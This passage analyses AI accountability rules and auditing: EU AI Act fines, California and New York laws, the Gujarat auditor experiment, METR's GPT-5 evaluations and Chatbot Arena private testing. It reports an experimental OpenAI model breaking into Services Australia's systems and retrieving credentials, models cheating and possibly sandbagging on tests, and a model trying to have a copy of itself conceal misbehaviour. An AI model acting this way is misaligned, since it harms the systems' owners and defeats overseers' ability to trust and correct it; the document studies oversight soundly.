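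The firm has considerable control over who reads the exit report. The Commission and the board of national regulators may see it only if the firm agrees, and the national authority may publish it only if both the authority and the firm agree. Suppose a hiring tool does well in most tests but badly with older applicants. The firm could show a notified body its written proof and withhold the exit report. A sceptical assessor would treat the missing report as a bad sign, but only if the assessor knew that an exit report was required. The national authority has the report and must publish an annual account of its sandbox, including incidents and lessons, but that account need not name the firm.

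Article 78 protects trade secrets and source code that firms give to the authorities. Firms that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are protected from fines under the Act. They are also protected from fines under other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws took an active part and gave guidance. Firms must still pay for any damage their experiments do to third parties.

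This protection from fines matters less for now, because the amending regulation also postponed the duties on high-risk systems. A firm may still want a good exit report, which can speed up its route to market.

### Answers to officials' questions

Article 99 sets fines for giving national authorities or notified bodies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request". The maximum is €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article has applied since August 2025, although each country has to write its own penalty rules.

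The word "incomplete" covers selective disclosure well. If an authority asks the maker of the hiring tool for its error rates by age group and the firm leaves out the over-sixties, the firm can face this fine even if every figure in its reply is accurate. This fine does not apply if the authority never asks. The sandbox plan therefore matters, because officials who do not know about a weakness may agree to a plan that avoids it and then have no reason to ask about it.

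For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €20,000 for a misleading reply, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €100 million. Because the sandboxes give priority to small firms, many of the likely participants face the lowest maximum fines. The greater risk for a small firm that misleads the authority is losing its protection from other fines, since it would struggle to argue that it had acted in good faith.

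The AI Office has stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission must specify what it wants and why. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if their answer is incomplete.

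If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also use this power to investigate a serious risk across the EU, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access through the developer's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including through the source code. The UK AI Security Institute has to negotiate for such access.

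| | Article 99 | Article 91 | Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A national authority or notified body | The Commission | The AI Office, through the Commission |
| What it can require | A correct and complete reply | Documents and information about a general-purpose model | Access to the model for testing |
| Maximum fine | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
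| Applies from | August 2025 | August 2026 | August 2026 |

The amending regulation added powers of on-site inspection, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office can also accept binding commitments and impose penalties that grow until a firm complies. An on-site inspector may find a test result that nobody would have known to request in writing.

Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also give the AI Office a report before they put one of the riskiest models on the market. The report covers the model's dangers and the developer's safety measures, and it includes random samples of the inputs and outputs from the model's evaluations. Random sampling makes it harder for the developer to pick flattering examples from a test, but it cannot reveal a test that the developer left out of the report.

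### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and legislators then rewrote it to follow California's closely. It will take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

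| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
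| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who deal with critical safety risks | None specific to AI |

In California, large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a kind specified in the law. When they release a new frontier model, developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Google's slow and partial disclosure for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 led to a dispute about a voluntary promise, but would now be a legal matter.

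SB 53 also bars developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which can cover selective disclosure. If a developer ran twenty assessments of whether its model could help make a biological weapon and described only the nineteen reassuring ones, the state could argue that the summary was misleading even though every sentence in it was true. The developer would have a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

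Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Investigators can use these records to trace what was withheld, but only for tests that the developer ran, and the law does not specify which tests to run.

The ban and the duty to report cover a narrow range of bad news. A high error rate for older job applicants falls outside both, because it does not threaten a catastrophe. A reportable incident usually involves a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

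The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and only the attorney general can seek it. Bad publicity or a lawsuit may worry these companies more.

Employees may know about tests that officials have never heard of and so cannot ask about. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that it has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

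This protection does not cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who sees a hidden result. They may be able to rely on general employment law, as whistleblowers in New York must. In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and is not limited to catastrophic risks. But a worker has to believe that the company broke the law, and omitting a bad result that nobody asked for may not break it.

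### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these duties begin when a developer releases a model. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that intends to sell a very large model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass a computing threshold, so the AI Office may learn about some models before their release. It would probably not learn about a model that the developer intends only for its own staff.

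SB 53 goes further on internal use than the AI Act. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office does not receive the underlying results. It also has no list of internal models to compare with the summaries, so it could not easily notice if a summary was missing.

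An authority could partly solve this problem by asking a developer to list every model above a certain size that its staff or agents use, and every safety evaluation it ran on those models in the past three months. If the authority had the power to demand the list, a firm that left something out would have answered incompletely. Developers could fairly object to the volume, since a company may run thousands of evaluations in that time, most of them minor. The authority could accept a list of titles and dates, then choose a few evaluations to inspect more closely.

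### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how slowly a government can learn about an incident involving a company's internal model. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's account. OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model could not find the figure, so it broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and login credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

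The Medicare breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old training runs after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Poor monitoring can explain the 54 days before the team is known to have recorded it. Only in the remaining 29 days is OpenAI known to have been aware of the breach without telling the agency.

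OpenAI says it took the 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). It has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

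This explanation comes from OpenAI itself, and the email does not fit it very well. After four weeks, the company sent five paragraphs to an inbox for security tips from the public, saying it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the 28 September statement that Gibson quotes, lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this after sending the email. If so, its investigation was not complete when it sent the email, and it could have sent a similar one earlier.

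Other facts suggest that OpenAI did not deliberately conceal the breach. Services Australia apparently did not know about it until OpenAI reported it, so the company could have stayed silent. OpenAI also offered to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence. No public evidence shows that it waited for another reason, such as protecting its reputation. The case therefore documents a delay, and the explanation for it is plausible but untested.

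*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told Victoria's health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and a national health statistics institute on 24 September. The institute heard last, at about the time that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public. It was also the least affected, because the model failed to get past its access controls and seems to have downloaded only public material. The company would have told the agencies in much the same order if it had dealt with the worst breach first.

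The government was also slow. Services Australia did not look at the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. A duty to report achieves little if the report goes to an inbox that staff check once a day and nobody knows whom to tell next.

Neither EU nor California law would clearly have required OpenAI to report this breach. The model was still in development and not on the European market. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign that the model deceived OpenAI, so the breach probably was not a critical safety incident under California law. If it had been, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it, counting from 12 August. The report would have gone to a California office, and SB 53 does not require a developer to warn an agency whose systems its model has broken into.

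The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It recommended that the government consider mandatory safety reporting with deadlines, covering misbehaving models as well as cyber incidents. In November the government announced plans for an AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

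### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

The Australian review also suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. A company that reports an incident could then give prosecutors evidence against itself. Economists have studied how to set penalties so that firms report themselves anyway.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) compares the fine a firm can expect if it hides a breach with the fine it pays if it confesses. If the chance of detection is p and the full fine is F, a firm that hides a breach pays p × F on average. It will confess if the reduced fine for confessing, R, is no higher than that. If the regulator sets R at p × F or just below, deterrence barely changes because firms still expect to pay about as much for a breach, and the regulator no longer has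 to investigate the firms that confess.

The regulator can use the time it saves to check other firms, which can improve compliance. Suppose there are 100 firms, the full fine is €5 million, and the regulator can carry out 20 inspections a year. An inspection always finds a breach if there is one. The chance of detection is 20 per cent, so hiding a breach costs €1 million on average. Forty firms would save more than that by skipping a required safety test, so they skip it and don't disclose it.

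The regulator now offers a fine of just under €1 million to any firm that confesses, and all 40 firms that skipped the test accept. The 20 inspections then cover only the other 60 firms, so the chance of detection rises to 33 per cent and the expected fine for hiding a breach rises to €1.67 million. This lets the regulator raise the reduced fine to €1.3 million the following year. Suppose 15 of the 40 firms save less than €1.3 million by skipping the test. Those 15 now run it, and the other 25 still skip it and confess, because with 75 firms left to inspect the chance of detection is 27 per cent and the expected fine for hiding is €1.33 million. Breaches fall from 40 to 25 with the same staff.

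If the reduced fine is too low, leniency makes compliance worse. With a fine of €300,000, any firm that saves €500,000 by skipping the test would skip it, confess and keep the difference. The example also depends on firms knowing when they have broken the rules. A firm that avoids looking for faults has nothing to confess, so leniency may need to be combined with a duty to look for them.

Leniency can also give firms a financial reason to confess to trivial breaches. Suppose the regulator treats any confession as a sign of good character and halves that firm's chance of inspection, from 20 to 10 per cent. A firm hiding a serious breach could then confess to filing a form late and pay €10,000. The expected cost of hiding the serious breach would fall from €1 million to €500,000, so the firm would be €490,000 better off. This is a form of selective disclosure, since the firm reports something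 true but minor to look more honest than it is.

To prevent this, the regulator can reduce the penalty only for the breach the firm discloses and keep inspecting the firm for others. It can also increase the penalty if it later finds that the firm knew about something worse. Britain's data-protection sandbox offers regulatory comfort that works partly in this way. A minimum level of seriousness would keep officials from receiving too many minor reports, but California's is so high that the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

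Current laws make only limited use of reduced penalties for self-reporting. Article 99 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to consider whether a firm reported its own breach when they set a fine, but it fixes no discount, so a firm cannot calculate in advance what it would pay if it came forward. In California, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation leaves little room for a discount. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, a developer that hides an incident faces an expected penalty of at most $100,000 for that violation, and a report that damaged its reputation could easily cost more.

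A discount might not have led OpenAI to report the Medicare news any sooner. If OpenAI waited because it wanted a complete account, it needed a deadline for a first, partial report, with permission to correct it later. Regulators that want early reports should be careful about punishing honest mistakes in them. If a company expects to be fined for reporting that no credentials were taken and then learning two weeks later that some were, it has a good reason to wait until it is sure.

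## Who chooses and pays the auditor: Gujarat's factories and AI companies

Outside auditors can check the reports that companies must by law write about their own failures, but in most industries the company chooses and pays its auditor, which can encourage leniency. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether auditors report more honestly when someone else chooses and pays them. They ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

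### The market for clean reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to file a yearly environmental audit. A certified firm visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. An audit firm may serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and can lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. A factory that does not file an audit risks losing its water and electricity.

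In practice, factories shopped around for auditors. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Factories that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the required measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mainly as a formality.

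### Changing who chooses and pays

For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 randomly selected factories under new rules, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a modest profit.
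- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Nobody had told the auditors that this could happen. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows how many readings exceeded the legal limit.

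| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Factory under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Rechecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Auditors hired by the factories reported only about a third as many violations as the rechecks found. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

The false readings also tended to fall just under the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73 per cent of the hired auditors' readings were at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest audit and an honest recheck of one factory can differ, but that variation would not make the audit readings cluster just below the limit while the rechecks spread out on both sides of it.

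Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories under the old rules. The new rules therefore changed how firms behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

The experiment mostly uncovered auditors reporting false numbers, which is fabrication rather than selective disclosure. But the factories could also be selective. About 30 per cent of them filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty factories were the ones that didn't file. Factories in both groups also knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their filters harder on those days. An AI company that tidies up a model before a scheduled test has a similar advantage, which better incentives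 for the auditor would not remove.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mainly because waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had good reason to believe those readings, since the same factories had polluted heavily before.

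The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to punish them severely.

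### Which parts of the reform mattered

The factories under the new rules got random assignment, central payment, higher fees and rechecks all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors receive a good fee but nobody rechecks their work, they can keep the money or pass some of it back to the factory. If colleges recheck the readings but factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win work. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

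The evidence for the accuracy bonus, which began a year later, is separate but weaker. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no such jump at the other factories. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that auditors still working under the old rules became more accurate after a recheck at one of their factories.

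The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They measured the effects for only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that did the rechecks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised internal safety controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It leaves open whether these steps should later become law (Rugaber, Weissert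 and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of the year each company will hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

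| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | AI companies' commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | Not stated, presumably the company |
| Independent rechecks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings | None announced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year | None announced |
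| Deadline for the report | 15 February each year | 15 February each year | None |

AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did under the rules that produced false reports. The AI companies' arrangement is looser in one respect. Gujarat's factories had to file their audits with a regulator, but none of the dated commitments requires an AI company to show its auditor's report to the government or the public. Each company will also hire its auditor a month before it has to settle its own minimum standards, so the auditor may be checking the company against standards the company wrote.

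This does not show that the AI auditors will be lenient. They have not reported yet, and a well-known firm auditing one of the world's most closely watched companies has more reputation to lose than a small laboratory in Surat. The lender Upstart also signed the contract with its monitor, Relman Colfax, which still published an unwelcome finding. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets can have stronger reasons to do good work, but add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

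### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

An auditor can depend on a company even if it takes no fee. METR, the evaluation group whose staff helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents, has tested models from several developers. It accepts no payment for this work, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and free use of them, so METR relies on their goodwill, as the government institutes do.

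The testing of OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, shows how much a tester's conclusions can depend on what the company supplies. Four months earlier, METR had warned that its test of OpenAI's o3 could not rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers much more access than usual. METR's head, Beth Barnes, said this access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

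METR used AI to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote while working on tasks. This helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging, and also revealed many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a written "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

Such answers are useful because a tester cannot observe everything that affects a result. Suppose a developer has trained a model to keep any mention of cheating out of its written reasoning. A tester who reads that reasoning may find nothing wrong unless the developer discloses the training. Without a checklist, the developer could say nothing about it, whereas a false answer would at least put its dishonesty on record. But a written assurance is still the company's own account, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that auditors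 working at this level take such statements largely at face value.

METR's results also applied to only one version, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also offered a "pro" setting, which ran the same model with more computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company did not repeat its own safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the existing results a strong guide. That is a reasonable way to save time, but OpenAI made that judgement itself, and extra computing power can improve a model's performance.

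METR left some material out of its public report on GPT-5. In an online comment, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details and specific wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. METR could judge this because it had seen the full text, which readers had not. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators who work inside a company also state whether redactions matter.

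METR's confidence in its results rested partly on the checklist, but the checklist's exact wording was among the things withheld, so readers still had to trust METR about it. The wording mattered because a company could honestly answer "no" to a narrow question such as "Did you train the model to hide sandbagging?" even if it had done something similar for another reason.

METR has also reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, though at the lowest of the paper's four levels.

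### OpenAI's power to block a conclusion

METR described its terms with OpenAI more fully when it tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

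In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight", although it considered the arrangement a big step forward.

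There is no sign that OpenAI used this power to suppress bad news. It shared embarrassing incidents, and METR published them in outline. But if METR learned something in confidence that made the model look too dangerous to release, OpenAI could lawfully keep that conclusion out of the report, and METR could publish only what it could support with public information.

### Proposed standards for auditors

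Two recent proposals would set the terms of such work before a dispute arises. One is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a body for outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI and cites several of its rules. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and their pay must not depend on their findings. They should choose their own methods and criteria for success, and a clear agreement should specify what they may do with the access they get.

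*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further. AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, published it in January 2026. The paper warns that an auditor with a guaranteed fee may still be lenient with a company in the hope of future work. It therefore calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that do not make them depend on the companies they audit, with progress by the end of 2026. The accord's signatories will have hired their auditors by the same deadline, apparently in the usual way.

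The proposal divides audits into four levels. The table shows how well each would detect a company that hides something.

| Level | Access | What it can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several weeks' use of the model through an interface, and some internal information | Obvious faults, but no deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of access to systems, internal documents and staff | Favourable results picked from a larger set | $1 million or more |
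| 3 | Full access for several years | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks, including on computer hardware | Deliberate deception and selective disclosure | Several million dollars a year |

At the second level, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public gets. This would make it hard for a company to hide that it had reported only its best results. At the time of publication, only the first level was achievable. The second needed better ways to protect trade secrets, and the two highest were not yet technically feasible.

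If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. This would put the economists' unravelling argument into practice, because the auditor would know which documents should exist and could draw conclusions when the company withheld them. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not change the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would see the full report even if the public got a redacted one.

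*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. This body could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would make it the nearest equivalent to the colleges that rechecked readings in Gujarat. The nearest equivalent to Gujarat's central pool is a proposal in Tech Policy Press for AI companies to pay into a shared assessment fund.

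The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, would launch that fund. If it also chose who received the money, auditors would still have to please the companies as a group, though not individually. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as something to use "where appropriate", which leaves a company considerable room to decide against one. Copying the Gujarat experiment would require someone independent of the companies to assign the auditors and set their fees.

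### Too few auditors

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked on the factories in the study, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. AI has far fewer qualified people, and many of them own shares in the companies they would audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that banning all these shareholders could leave too few auditors, so it would bar them only from leading an audit of a company in which they hold shares directly. The institute behind the paper has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder.

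The small number of clients is also a problem. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories of the accord, all paying equal fees, would get almost 17 per cent of its income from each.

Random assignment is harder with a small pool of auditors, but still useful. Even if only three firms are competent, a company that cannot choose among them gains nothing from one firm's reputation for leniency. Assignments might have to last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books. Guidance could also help newcomers enter the field. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science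 (2026), which links institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document for outside evaluators.

### Leaks and cost

An auditor with deep access could leak a model's weights or carry one company's secrets to another. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how technical access makes an audit better but less secure, and how in-house auditors are more secure but less independent. Companies can reduce the risk by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers, as buyers' advisers do before some mergers. But these precautions slow the work, as they did for Upstart's monitor.

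Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A first-level AI audit would cost over 300 times the $900 that the central pool paid for each factory, but even a $1 million audit would be a tiny share of a large developer's revenue. Smaller developers would find it harder to pay. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice calls for developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, which removes one expense for auditors.

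### Chimneys are easier to measure than models

A more basic objection is that Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants with standard equipment and compared them with legal limits, whereas AI testers have few agreed limits and their results can depend heavily on how they score the tests. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, at which GPT-5.6 Sol would fail half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement, and relied partly on other scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

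A bonus for accuracy would be difficult to apply to results like these, because two honest auditors could choose different rules for what counts as cheating and report figures more than 20 times apart. The Gujarat researchers could also average over hundreds of factories, so chance differences between audits and rechecks largely cancelled out. With six AI companies and a few models each, a single large gap between an audit and its recheck might reflect leniency, a different method or chance.

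In AI, though, a developer can store an exact copy of a model and let another team run the same test on it, whereas a factory's smoke has changed by the time a second inspector arrives. If both teams fix their methods beforehand, including how to count cheating, a recheck could reveal whether the first auditor reported its results faithfully. It could not show whether the auditor had chosen the right tests, so an auditor eager to please a client could pass every recheck by running only easy tests.

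## Recording every test: Chatbot Arena and clinical trial registers

An auditor who repeats a company's test can confirm the result, but can't tell how many other tests the company ran. Outsiders can rarely count these unreported tests, but researchers counted some on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. It is run privately, not by a regulator, and developers could test many versions of a model there in private before publishing a score. Medicine has tried for two decades to expose unreported tests by making researchers register their trials before they start.

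### Meta's 27 private versions

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, giving a model more credit for beating a strong opponent. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of their contests, and a model 10 points ahead about 51 per cent. Journalists and AI companies follow the ranking closely, so a high place is good publicity.

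In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers used Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete there. They had complained to the organisers that a Cohere model appeared in too few contests, and learned in the discussions that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model.

From January to March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests, recording which models took part and how the models identified themselves. They found 27 private versions from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers did not cover all of the site's specialised leaderboards.

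The researchers could not see the private versions' scores, so their evidence shows that Meta made many attempts whose results the public never saw, but not that the score Meta published was its highest.

### How much hidden attempts can add

Singh and colleagues first estimated the gain with a simulation. They gave a family of imaginary models an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score as the family grew. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in their main text. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depended on how much the scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The two figures support this objection. If scores follow a bell curve, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27.

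The researchers also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model on the site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes the best of several scores benefits from this noise. With a margin of error of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

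Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and part of that gap may have reflected a real difference between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that users keep voting after a release, which gradually removes the effect of a lucky early score. It estimates the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. A regulator that receives one set of safety results before a launch does not get a similar flow of new evidence to correct them.

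As with repeated runs of one test, hidden attempts inflate the best score less when the versions are similar. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many versions a developer could have hidden before a published lead stopped being convincing. In its examples, 27 related versions required the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. It also examines the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed questions. One top-ranked model's lead would still be convincing if its developer had tried 13 versions in private, but not if it had tried 27, unless those versions were very similar. Nearly all the other leads examined were too small to be convincing even if developers had hidden nothing.

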